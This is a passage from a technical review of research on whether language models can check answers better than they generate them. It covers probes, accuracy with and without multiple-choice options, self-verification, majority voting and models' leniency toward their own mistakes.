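The probe is a separate classifier trained by people who knew the right answers, so its ranking might reflect something it learned in training rather than what the model had stored. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test set, so it can't have learned who makes the Volvo B58 from this training. They found that 1,000 questions worked almost as well.

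*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. It compared facts in that data with news from after the model's release. Probes scored 71 to 83 per cent on the training facts but only 51 to 64 per cent on the news. If the probes had supplied the facts themselves, they should have done equally well on both. However, the researchers kept only news questions that the models consistently failed in open form, so these may also have been harder for other reasons.

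A more serious concern is that the probe may have learned to detect the reference database's style of naming rather than truth. All the right answers in its training set matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were random outputs of the model. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand also had the database's style. They could test this by adding wrong names from the same database as well. The gain from choosing among the model's own answers doesn't depend on the added ones, but it is small. Choosing with the probe gave the right answer on 23.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 22.3 per cent for choosing the most probable answer.

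Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models wrote out the conclusions of logic problems, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Many of the wrong conclusions were fragments, which are easy to spot. Names of people and companies offer fewer such clues.

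Villuri and colleagues also suspect that much so-called hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B to verify 1,200 conclusions, half of them right, and it answered yes to every one. A probe ranked a right conclusion above a wrong one 96 per cent of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89 per cent of the time, and moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe reached 98.9 per cent and the output scores 98.0. The smaller model's main problem was a bias towards answering yes. Such a bias can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K does not depend on a threshold.

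Another of their results may apply to *Inside-Out*, however. When the replies were arbitrary letters instead of words, the 4-billion-weight model's scores were almost exactly reversed for one order of the options. Gekhman and colleagues' checking prompt also asked for a letter, "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, so asking for "yes" or "no" might have narrowed the gap. By their definition, hidden knowledge must exceed what any external method can measure, and they tried three external methods.

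Probes can also succeed by detecting which questions are easy. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. The model's own states had an advantage, of about 5 per cent, only on factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They had no advantage in maths. K compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out. But a second model's hidden states might rank the answers equally well, in which case the ranking would not show what the first model in particular had stored.

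Finally, a probe may track whether the model judges an answer to be correct instead of whether it is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected right answers that models rejected when asked to check them and wrong answers that they accepted. Lu fitted probes to predict correctness on maths problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, across four models, the probes tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu chose these cases because the model was confidently mistaken, so they don't show how often probes go wrong in general. The probe in *Inside-Out* ranked answers better than the checking prompt did, which suggests that it did not only track the models' judgements, provided that the prompt measured those judgements fairly.

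## Exam questions with the answer options removed

Probes can find answers that a model holds but doesn't produce. However, they need access to the model's internal computations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A simpler test, which anyone can run, is to ask a model the same exam question with and without its answer options. This comparison also helps in interpreting published results. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, note that three of the four datasets in OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were multiple-choice. They also cite an analysis of ChatGPT conversations in which only 7 per cent of requests resembled a multiple-choice question.

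### Medicine, the atmosphere and the news

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical questions, both with and without answer options. About half the questions came from the American medical licensing exam, and the rest from Indian entrance exams and a set of practice cases. When there were no options, the models wrote their own answers, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each one meant the same as the official answer. A human expert checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with 49.

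Average accuracy fell from 82.3 per cent with options to 50.9 per cent without, and each model lost between 24 and 40 points. Guessing explains only a little of this drop. Correcting the score with options for chance lowers it to 76.4 per cent, which leaves a verification advantage of about 25 points.

Guessing does account for another of Nananukul and Kejriwal's findings, that multiple choice makes small models look closer to large ones than they are. The larger model from each company led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 without. With four options, correcting for guessing multiplies any difference between two scores by 4/3, which turns 10.1 into 13.5. The options therefore narrowed the lead only by giving the smaller models more lucky guesses.

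Competition among answers could explain the remaining 25 points, as it could for the basketball scores. Both medical scores fit a d′ of about 2 if a typical question has about 30 plausible wrong answers.

The open version may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Licensing questions often ask for the most appropriate next step, and a doctor could defend more than one. The options show which of these the examiner had in mind, but when they are removed, the judge still accepts only the official answer. Before making a similar comparison, Raman and colleagues removed questions that were incomplete or referred to their options, which left only 63 per cent of one collection.

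The models may also have reasoned less without options. Nananukul and Kejriwal's cost records show that the models used about 2,200 tokens per multiple-choice question and 700 per open one, counting both prompt and reply. Some of the difference must come from longer prompts, since the first figure includes 500 questions that came with a research abstract. But the two models that lost the most points, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, used only about 200 tokens per open question, including the question itself, so they can't have written much reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models trained on medical text rely more on the options, but shorter reasoning would also explain the larger losses.

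Numerical answers can be checked without judging free text. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 670 problems in atmospheric science, each with four options. The model either chose a letter or, without seeing the options, wrote a short program that the researchers ran to get the answer. Even when they accepted any program result within 20 per cent of the official answer, scores with options were 20 to 39 points higher than without them, after correcting for chance.

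Some of that gap came from mistakes in the official answers. Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing those templates raised the program scores by 6 to 18 points but the option scores by only 2 to 6, which reduced the gap to between 12 and 27 points. When the official answer was wrong, the models' programs usually did not produce it, but the models still often chose it from the list. Choosing the official answer therefore does not always mean that a model recognized a correct answer.

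Having to write a program could also have held the models back. On a different set of problems, Ran and colleagues found that capable models scored within about 3 points of the same result whether they answered with a program or in prose. They treat the gap measured for the weakest models as an upper limit.

The gap was smaller for news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about BBC stories published the same day. On 850 paired items, the chatbots were right 86.9 per cent of the time when given five options, and 70 to 71 per cent of the time without options, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The gap may have been smaller because the chatbots found many of the answers online, so the options helped less.

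| Test | With options | Corrected for chance | Without options | Verification advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, average of 12 models (Nananukul and Kejriwal) | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% | 25.5 |
| Atmosphere, GPT-5.5 (Ran and colleagues) | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| Atmosphere, Gemini 3.1 Pro (Ran and colleagues) | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| Atmosphere, DeepSeek V4 Flash (Ran and colleagues) | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
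| News, average of 6 chatbots (Suzgun and colleagues) | 86.9% | 83.6% | 70.2–71.1% | 12.5–13.4 |

The atmospheric figures include the problems with faulty official answers.

### Four routes to the right option

A model that can't produce an answer may still pick it out of a list in at least four ways:

- **Recognition.** The right option seems right when the model considers it.
- **Elimination.** The model rules out the other options and takes the one that is left.
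- **Working back.** The model tries each option in the problem to see which one fits.
- **Picking the nearest.** The model works out a wrong result and takes the option closest to it.

The comparison with human memory concerns recognition. Working backward from the options is also a way of checking an answer, but it depends more on calculation than on memory. Picking the option nearest to the model's own result isn't checking, because that result contradicts the option.

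Ran and colleagues found that when a model's program gave a badly wrong value, its multiple-choice reply often arrived at the same value and then selected the closest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its own value was not on the list. Raman and colleagues studied how common this behaviour is, using 27 models and 15 sets of questions. Among the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without, they found it in only about 23 per cent. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, although the share may be higher in tests made up entirely of calculations.

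The evidence that models eliminate wrong options comes from Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*. They showed twelve models the options without the question and told them to use any strategy to find the answer. All twelve did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on a set of school science questions. The researchers then read 180 samples of reasoning from three of the models. In some, the model discarded options that stated something false, for example about what spiders eat. In others, it recalled a fact that supported one option, noticed that several options belonged to the same category, or guessed the missing question and answered that. These guesses were essentially right 83 per cent of the time when the model's answer was correct and 9 per cent when it was wrong.

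A few samples relied on superficial cues, for example by picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list, and such cues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Written reasoning doesn't always show what led a model to its answer, so Balepur and colleagues ran several checks. They found, for example, that GPT-5 could predict a model's choice from its reasoning more than 90 per cent of the time. The experiment shows what models can do without the question, but not how often they use the same strategies when they can read it.

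Working back from the options has the least evidence behind it. Raman and colleagues mention that they observed "plug-and-chug" tactics in their earlier study of economics problems, which presumably means trying the options out in the problem. Ran and colleagues cite other work on the possibility. Neither group counts how often it happens. One could measure it by comparing problems where substitution is easy, such as finding the root of an equation, with problems where it is impossible.

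The benefit that remains after these three may be recognition, but no one has isolated it, though there is some evidence about when the options help. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, found that models kept about half of their score on six sets of questions about videos when they couldn't see the video (between a quarter and a third after correcting for chance). They also tested programs that search a video step by step, showing them the options only after the search had finished. In all 18 comparisons, the scores were within 3.4 points of those from the usual test, in which the options are visible from the start. The options therefore helped mainly with choosing an answer rather than finding evidence.

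Raman and colleagues found that options helped much less when a model reasoned first, then saw the options and had to reply at once with a letter. This is compatible with the video result, because the video programs had access to the evidence they had collected when they chose, and could think about the options. Together, the results suggest that much of the advantage comes from reasoning about the options, which would include eliminating some and working back from others as well as careful recognition.

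### The same question, twice

Average scores don't show whether a model that chooses the right option for a question can also answer it without the options. Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, compared the two formats question by question. They wrote 1,080 questions about 360 recordings of ten minutes to more than two hours, and asked each question both with four options and with none. Graders scored the open answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria.

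For the five strongest models, Huang and colleagues counted scores of at least 0.8 as right and scores of at most 0.2 as wrong. They set aside the 39 per cent of cases in between, where a case is one model's pair of answers to one question. The table gives the rest as shares of all cases.

| | Open answer right | Open answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right option | 21% | 19% |
| Chose a wrong option | 6% | 15% |

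Some of the 19 per cent were lucky guesses. If the models guessed blindly whenever they didn't know the answer, the 15 per cent they missed both times would be three quarters of their guesses, and the other quarter, 5 per cent, would have been right by luck. That leaves about 14 per cent in which the options helped by more than luck.

One of these questions asked when the first customer in a ten-minute recording begins to speak. The options were 8:24, 9:10, 8:12 and 6:42, and all five models correctly chose 8:12. Without the options, they answered 4:55, 8:44, 1:14, 8:31 and 5:28. If each model had chosen the option nearest to its own answer, two would have chosen 8:24 and three 6:42, so that doesn't explain their success. Two of the models quoted the customer's opening sentence in their open answers but gave the wrong time for it. A model could have found the right option by checking what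 happens at each of the four times, which is much easier than recalling when an event happened. This is one of the clearest cases of recognition without recall in these studies, although Huang and colleagues picked it as an illustration.

Removing the options had the largest effect overall on questions about times, where the models' open score was only 53 per cent of their multiple-choice score. On counting questions, they did almost as badly with options as without. Seeing the right number among four is little help to a model that hasn't kept track of the events, because it would still have to count them to check.

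### Right answers lost when the options appear

In 6 per cent of the cases, a model gave the right answer in the open format and then chose a wrong option. This looks like the failure that Tulving found in people, who could recall words that they didn't recognize. With partly right answers left out, the models chose the right option in 66 per cent of all cases, and in 78 per cent of the cases where their open answer was right. The second figure is close to the 77 per cent predicted by the curve that Tulving and Wiseman fitted to human experiments.

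The match is probably a coincidence. The human experiments mostly used words that people had studied in pairs, and the options in the audio test gave the models a one in four chance of guessing right. Huang and colleagues also set aside 39 per cent of the answers, which could have raised or lowered the figure.

Tulving's explanation, that the recognition test lacked the cue from the recall test, doesn't fit the audio test. The model had the same recording and question both times, and the recognition version only added the answer options. Under his rule, recognition should then be at least as good as recall. Something about the options must have caused the loss, unless it came from chance variation between two attempts.

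Chance variation could explain the total, since a model that gets a question right nine times in ten in either format would give a right open answer and a wrong choice 9 per cent of the time. But it is a poor explanation for one question Huang and colleagues describe, which asked for a summary. All five models gave the right answer in the open format, but four of them then chose wrong options that were more dramatic than the right one. This is closer to the false recognition of "needle" after a list of sewing words than to Tulving's recognition failure, since the models chose a tempting distractor rather than losing access to the right answer. Similarly, a list of wrong candidates slightly lowered open accuracy in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

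Huang and colleagues' selection method makes such distractors more likely. They kept a question only if a model got it wrong both when it read the question and options without hearing the audio and when it also read a transcript. This removes questions that are easy to guess, but favours those whose wrong options look attractive to a model with only part of the information. Options may therefore mislead models less often in ordinary exams than in this test. To find out, researchers could ask every question several times in each format and look for those that a model reliably answers correctly without options and reliably misses with them.

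### Human examinees

In a 2003 meta-analysis, Michael Rodriguez combined studies that had given people both multiple-choice and written-answer tests. When the two tests used the same questions, people's scores on them correlated almost perfectly after he corrected for measurement error. The correlation was lower when the questions differed, especially if the written test required essays.

The correlation between two tests is high when the same people do well on both, even if scores on one are much lower. If removing the options lowered every student's score by 30 points, the correlation would still be perfect. So the results for models don't necessarily contradict his, even though the gaps in the table are large.

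The better comparison is between the models' rankings with and without the options. In the news test the ranking stayed the same, whichever of the three models graded the answers. In the audio test, removing the options moved Gemini 3 Flash from fourth of five models to first and Gemini 3.1 Pro from second to third. Five or six models are too few to tell which result is typical, and the audio models were much closer in ability than students in a class usually are.

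People also use some of the same strategies. Balepur and colleagues compare the models' strategies with those of students who use partial knowledge to make a better guess.

Models may have seen the questions before, an advantage that examiners try to deny to students. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the options and asked it to write the missing question, and the models reconstructed between 9 and 27 per cent of the questions. A model might remember the question or infer it from the options. On the questions that a model could reconstruct, its accuracy was 7.4 points higher than on the others in the multiple-choice format, and 14.5 points higher in the open format. If this difference comes from memory, having seen a question helps more when the options are missing, and the gap between the formats would be about 7 points wider on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. However,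 the difference may also arise because easy questions are easier to reconstruct.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also compare the models with doctors. With the options, the best models scored 94.7 per cent on the licensing questions, against 87 per cent for human experts. The paper gives no human scores for the open version. Doctors might also lose many points without the options, so the drop alone can't show that the models understand medicine less well than doctors with the same score.

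### Checking an answer that comes alone

If a model still scores higher with the answer options than without them after correcting for chance, that is some evidence that it could help check answers. The gap shows that the model often has information about the right answer that it doesn't use when producing one. But someone who asks a model to check an answer usually gives it one candidate, not four, and some ways of earning marks in a multiple-choice exam don't work with only one.

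With a single candidate, the model has no other options to eliminate. If it works out a wrong value, it will probably reject a correct candidate that doesn't match, whereas in the exam it would have got the mark by picking the nearest option. Recognition and working backward from the answer still work with a single candidate, so only the part of the verification advantage that comes from these two is relevant. None of the studies measured that part separately.

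Judging a single answer also requires a threshold for accepting it, which a multiple-choice test does not, so two models with the same exam score could differ widely in how many wrong answers they accept. The examiners' distractors are only one sample of the mistakes people make, and a user's mistake could be easier or harder to spot than those distractors.

Raman and colleagues partly tested rejection by replacing the right answer in some questions with a statement that no other option was correct, so the model had to reject all the others. The 70-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 chose this statement 58 per cent of the time when it was true and picked a wrong option the other 42 per cent. When the right answer was on the list, the model wrongly chose the statement only 6 per cent of the time. Its tendency to accept something from a list resembles acceptance bias, but the test doesn't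 show how it would judge a single candidate, because it may choose a wrong option that merely looks better than the others.

Suzgun and colleagues ran a test closer to judging a single candidate answer. They changed a detail in questions about the news so that each question rested on a false premise. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on the ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these, and the most easily misled one accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Nobody had asked the chatbots to check the detail, and a direct request might make them more careful. Still, nobody could have told from their high scores with options that they would accept so many false statements.

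## Models judging answers written by models

In most of the tests described so far, the wrong candidate answers came from an examiner, a researcher or a user with a false belief. But developers often have a model check answers that it wrote itself. The model writes several answers to a question and picks one, or it judges its own work and then trains on the answers it accepted.

Memory tests have no close counterpart to a model judging its own answers. In a memory test, the experimenter chooses the distractors, but when a model writes the candidates, the distractors are its own most likely mistakes. The nearest human case is Tulving and Thomson's experiment, in which people often failed to recognize studied words that they had just written down. But those people rejected right answers, whereas a model checking its own work may accept wrong ones.

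Signal detection theory shows why this is likely. A model with a d′ of 2 picks the right answer over 30 wrong ones about half the time, and over a single wrong one chosen at random 92 per cent of the time. But a wrong answer that the model produced itself is the strongest of the 30, which is typically about 2 standard deviations above their average, or about as strong as a typical right answer. It must also have been stronger than the right answer to that question, or the model wouldn't have produced it. If the model judges by the same signals, it will choose the same wrong answer again.

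Checking therefore helps only if it uses something the first attempt did not, such as a calculation done in reverse. The one exception is that random sampling sometimes produces an answer to which the model gives a low probability, and a judge with the same signals could discard it. But majority voting, which means asking the question many times and taking the most common answer, could also discard it without any judgement. A model's judgement has to beat majority voting before we can count it as a separate ability.

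### Choosing among four of its own answers

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts generation and verification on a common scale. A model first writes four answers to a question. Its generation score is the mark for one of the four picked at random, which amounts to asking the question once. Its verification score is the mark for the answer it picks as best after reading all four. Random picking would match the generation score on average, so any gain over that score is a verification advantage, with no need to correct for guessing.

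They tested fourteen models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on four tasks: school maths problems, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and open requests whose answers GPT-4 marked out of 10. On average across the models, choosing lowered the score by 0.8 points in maths and 1.0 in trivia, and barely changed the scores on the other two tasks. The only statistically reliable gains were in trivia, where Llama 2 70B rose from 53.2 to 56.4 per cent and GPT-3.5 from 67.1 to 69.2.

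One model, Llama 2 7B, accounts for the trivia average. Its score fell from 37.1 to 20.2 per cent, partly because it did not name any of the four options on about a quarter of the questions, and the researchers gave it the score of its worst answer on those. Without this model, the average is a gain of only 0.2 points. The strongest models gained on most tasks, but usually by about a point.

The test could also fail to detect a real ability to choose the better answer. Choosing matters only when some of the four answers are right and others are wrong. The researchers kept the sampling fairly conservative so that all four would be probable answers. GPT-4 Turbo got 93.6 per cent of the maths problems right in a single attempt, so perfect choices could have added at most 6.4 points.

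Jiang and colleagues then looked for the cause. Neither more worked examples in the prompt nor written explanations made a consistent difference. Two Google models trained to fill gaps in a text, instead of predicting the next token, gained 4 to 6 points on the trivia and misconception questions. This could mean that next-token training favours generation, but the two models also had different training data, and the researchers advise against a firm conclusion.

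In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the model's wrong trivia answers with right answers to other questions, and they multiplied or divided its wrong maths results by 100. Choosing then beat generating by a wide margin in trivia, and choosing improved for every model in maths. The new wrong answers were very easy to reject, since an answer to another question may be a city when the question asks for a singer. Still, the models and the questions were the same as before, so much of the missing verification advantage must come from the difficulty of rejecting a model's own mistakes.

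### Writing better than people, choosing worse

A year earlier, *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and crowd workers on thirteen language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Each task had two versions. In one, the participant wrote an answer and human judges decided whether it was acceptable. In the other, the participant picked the right answer from a list. On ten of the thirteen tasks, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them.

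The gap grew when the researchers made the distractors subtly wrong. On summaries of news articles, GPT-4 chose correctly every time from easy candidates but only 19 per cent of the time from hard ones. In the image test, a model's accuracy at picking the picture that matched a description fell from 100 to about 69 per cent. People stayed accurate at both levels of difficulty.

West and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to produce expert-like text without the understanding that a person would need first, and they urge "caution in interpreting artificial intelligence by analogy to human intelligence". Their claim compares models with people, and their results do not show that models generate better than they verify. In the image test, choosing from ordinary candidates was more accurate than drawing, as the analogy with recall and recognition predicts. Midjourney did the drawing and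 OpenCLIP did the choosing, so the test provides little evidence about how a model judges its own work.

The two scores also have different standards, since a writer gets the mark for any of the many acceptable summaries of an article, but only one candidate on the list counts as right. A model that writes a good summary and then picks a slightly inaccurate one has made a real mistake, but we can't measure the difference between its ability to write summaries and its ability to choose them.

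### Facts, puzzles and proofs

On factual questions the older result has held up. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models write 128 answers to each question and mark each answer once, then discarded the answers with low marks and measured how much more accurate the rest were. They call this gain the generation-verification gap. Davidson and colleagues use the same name for a gap measured with candidate answers that someone else supplied. On Natural Questions, a set of real search engine queries, Alibaba's Qwen2 72B got 41.5 per cent right and gained less than half a percentage point from checking. The smaller versions each gained less than one point.

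Song and colleagues suggest that a model can produce a fact only if the fact appeared in its training data, and that checking adds nothing to this. Davidson and colleagues found that models can verify facts they can't produce. Both can be true because the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues showed the model the right answer along with wrong answers it hadn't produced. In Song and colleagues' test, the right answer is present only if the model sometimes produces it, and all the wrong answers are the model's own.

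*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports much the same result with Qwen3-14B. The model wrote 32 answers to each question, and a probe picked one. The table compares the probe with majority voting.

| Questions | Right answer among the 32 | Majority vote | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.9% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| EntityQ | 44.7% | 30.6% | 31.5% |
| NQ-open | 69.5% | 49.2% | 45.8% |

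The right answer was often among the model's answers but neither method picked it, although some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. The probe did no better overall than counting, even though it had access to the model's internal computations. Similarly, in *Inside-Out*, a probe that chose among a model's own answers gained only 1.4 points.

Reasoning before judging can help, however, when a problem has working that a model can check. In Song and colleagues' experiments, it made medium-sized and large models more accurate on maths problems, while the smallest mostly gained nothing. The largest gain was on small sudoku puzzles, where Qwen2 72B rose from 8.8 to about 26 per cent. Qwen2 versions with 7 billion weights or fewer gained nothing on these puzzles, so a check that is easy in principle may still be too hard for a particular model. Song and colleagues suspect that models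 had seen many examples of checked maths in pretraining but few of checked sudokus.

Reasoning models can also judge their own programs and proofs to some extent. *V1* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares its own solutions in pairs. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the method solved 76.3 per cent of a set of programming problems when it chose the most informative pairs, and 72.5 per cent when it paired solutions at random. On a 2025 mathematics competition, adding these comparisons to a technique that merges solutions gave 93.3 per cent accuracy. Merging alone was about as accurate but took longer, so the comparisons mainly saved time.

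Training can improve a model's judgement too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), three models trained only to judge their own solutions became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them, and their reasoning was shorter. Solving and judging seem to depend on many of the same abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a strict division between search and judgement.

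Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested a standard form of self-checking on a larger scale in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in four datasets.

| Questions | First answer | Chosen by self-checking | Majority vote | Chosen by Weaver | Right answer among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 78.0% | 78.1% | 83.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
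| Graduate science | 42.9% | 43.1% | 47.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% |
| College subjects | 82.6% | 82.0% | 84.1% | 94.9% | 96.0% |
| Professional subjects | 69.9% | 69.5% | 74.4% | 90.2% | 92.0% |

Self-checking was never more than 0.2 points better than taking the first answer, and it did worse than majority voting on all four sets. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' result, in maths as well as in knowledge. Weaver, the study's own method, found most of the right answers. It uses 33 other models as judges and weights their votes by reliability, which it estimates from how often the judges agree, with marked answers for only about 1 per cent of the questions. The answers therefore contained plenty of information about which were right, but Llama's self-checking did not use it.

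### Accepting its own mistakes

A model that accepts its own wrong answers may be just as lenient with other models' answers. To test whether models are especially lenient with their own errors, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model had written them. The researchers then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

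All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher, depending on the model. If a model accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors, these ratios correspond to accepting about 78 and 93 per cent of its own.

The models were also lenient. When each judged its own answers, it accepted 71 per cent of the wrong ones on average, and about half of the verdicts were wrong. The problem seems to be especially bad with medical images. In a comparison using five of the models, the share of wrong answers accepted was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones.

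Hiding the candidate answer and having the model solve the problem again is a limited remedy. When Jin and colleagues tried this on questions that the models had got wrong, the second attempt gave the same error or a compatible one in 79 per cent of cases. The signal-detection account predicts this, since a second attempt draws on the same signals as the first.

Jin and colleagues got better results by asking a narrower question. They had the model name the visible feature that separated its answer from a rival, such as the side of the body. The same model then reported what the image showed, in a fresh session and without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that solved the problem again. An earlier version of the check caught 24 per cent of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12 per cent of the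 rightly accepted ones.

The errors of a stronger model are also harder to spot, whichever judge checks them. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models, including GPT-4o, judge one another's answers in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Judges rejected far fewer of the wrong answers written by stronger models. The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain this, because judges rejected wrong answers about as often on hard questions as on easy ones. They did accept right answers less often on hard questions. Song and colleagues also found that checking helps less when the writer is stronger and more when the judge is stronger.

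*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a judge may miss errors. The judge may share the writer's weaknesses, or the writer's mistakes may be too subtle for the judge to catch. A judge from another model family helps with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

Repeating the check does little to fix either problem. Suppose that a judge always accepts half of a model's errors and has a 20 per cent chance of accepting each of the others on any check. A single check lets through 60 per cent of the errors, and requiring three acceptances in a row still lets through 50.4 per cent. If the judge instead had an independent 60 per cent chance of accepting every error on each check, only 21.6 per cent would get through all three. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives the general theory behind this calculation and concludes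 that a judge has to be tested on errors from the model it will check. A judge that rejects random errors almost perfectly may still accept the mistakes that model tends to make. This is also a reason to distrust multiple-choice scores as a measure of self-checking, since examiners, rather than the model, write the wrong options.

### When a weak check helps

The argument against self-checking is that the weakness that causes a model's error also leads the model to approve it. The reply is that the judge doesn't have to be good if the model often writes the right answer, because a small preference for right answers adds up over many samples.

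Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, and each answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a 50 per cent chance of being one particular mistake and a 10 per cent chance of being some other mistake. A random answer is right 40 per cent of the time. Majority voting does worse, because the most common mistake usually gets the most votes. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes the same failure, in which voting amplifies an error because the right answer is in the minority.

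The model could then check each of its 100 answers and vote only with those it accepts. Suppose its judgement is poor, and it accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones. On average, 28 copies of the right answer and 25 copies of the most common wrong answer pass, so the right answer now has a narrow lead. The table gives the probability that the right answer wins the vote, assuming that the model judges each answer independently.

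| Right answer | Favourite mistake | Mistake accepted | Right answer wins without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 14% | 66% |
| 40% | 50% | 90% | 14% | 2% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the first row, a judge barely better than chance raises the result from 14 to 66 per cent. In the second, the model accepts its most common mistake nine times in ten, as a model that tends to accept its own errors might, and checking does more harm than good. In the third, the right answer is too rare for the judge to reverse the vote. The mistake is eight times as common, so the judge would have to accept right answers at more than eight times the rate at which it accepts the mistake.

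Some questions need no judge. If the wrong answers were scattered, with six different mistakes at 10 per cent each, voting alone would find the right answer almost every time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a bound for this. If the right answer has probability *p*₁, the wrong ones have probabilities *p*₂ to *p*ₖ, and the model answers *N* times, the probability that the right answer wins is at least

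1 − Σ exp(−*N*(√*p*₁ − √*p*ᵢ)²),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers and *p*₁ is the largest probability. With 100 answers and the six scattered mistakes, this is 99.97 per cent. The bound depends on how far the right answer leads each rival, so what matters is whether the model's errors spread out or pile up on one answer.

A model's wrong answers are often concentrated on the same questions. In the Weaver experiment, Llama answered graduate science questions with four options each, and on 19 per cent of them it never gave the right answer in 100 attempts. Blind guessing would have been right about 25 times. Weaver also has trouble with very hard competition problems, where so few of the sampled answers are right that even good judges struggle to find one.

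Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights, so any difference comes from the reasoning. Althoubi had versions with 8 billion and 32 billion weights answer every question in five sets eight times in each mode, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. This probability rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for example from 38 to 51 per cent for the smaller model on competition maths.

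A reasoning model's errors are therefore more often the same wrong answer repeated. But reasoning also prevents many errors, and on average it cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37 to 14 per cent. Voting can go wrong mainly on those questions. The two effects roughly cancelled on competition maths, where voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

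Althoubi then tried to improve the vote by giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident about. Across 280 comparisons, covering seven weighting methods, eight models and five sets of questions, the weighted vote was never reliably better than a plain majority. The two votes gave the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time. Without reasoning, the 8-billion-weight model gave its right answers a higher probability than its wrong ones, but with reasoning, a high probability was a sign of error.

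## Judgements that need a fact recalled first

In the tests so far, the candidate was usually an answer to the question itself, such as a name, a date or a worked solution. But people also ask models to check claims that follow from a fact without stating it. "She was born on 2 October" contains the date, so it can cue the memory of it. To judge "She was born in an even month", which doesn't contain the date, a person has to recall October and then work out that it is the tenth month.

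In terms of the two-stage theory, the second claim brings back the search that a candidate normally makes unnecessary. Suppose someone recalls the fact with probability *r*, draws the right conclusion from it with probability *t*, and guesses between yes and no if either step fails. Then

share correct = *rt* + (1 − *rt*)/2.

The score corrected for guessing is *rt*, which is at most *r*, so the verification advantage should vanish, or turn negative if the second step is hard. A claim that compares two people needs two recalls, so its corrected score is at most *r*², or 81 per cent if *r* is 90 per cent.

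This argument applies only to claims that depend on the exact fact. Someone who has forgotten a person's birth date may still know that the person was born before 1950, so a vague claim about the date can be easier to judge than the date is to recall.

### Questions about 100,000 invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested small models on claims that follow from a fact. They trained the models from scratch on generated biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996 and studied Communications.

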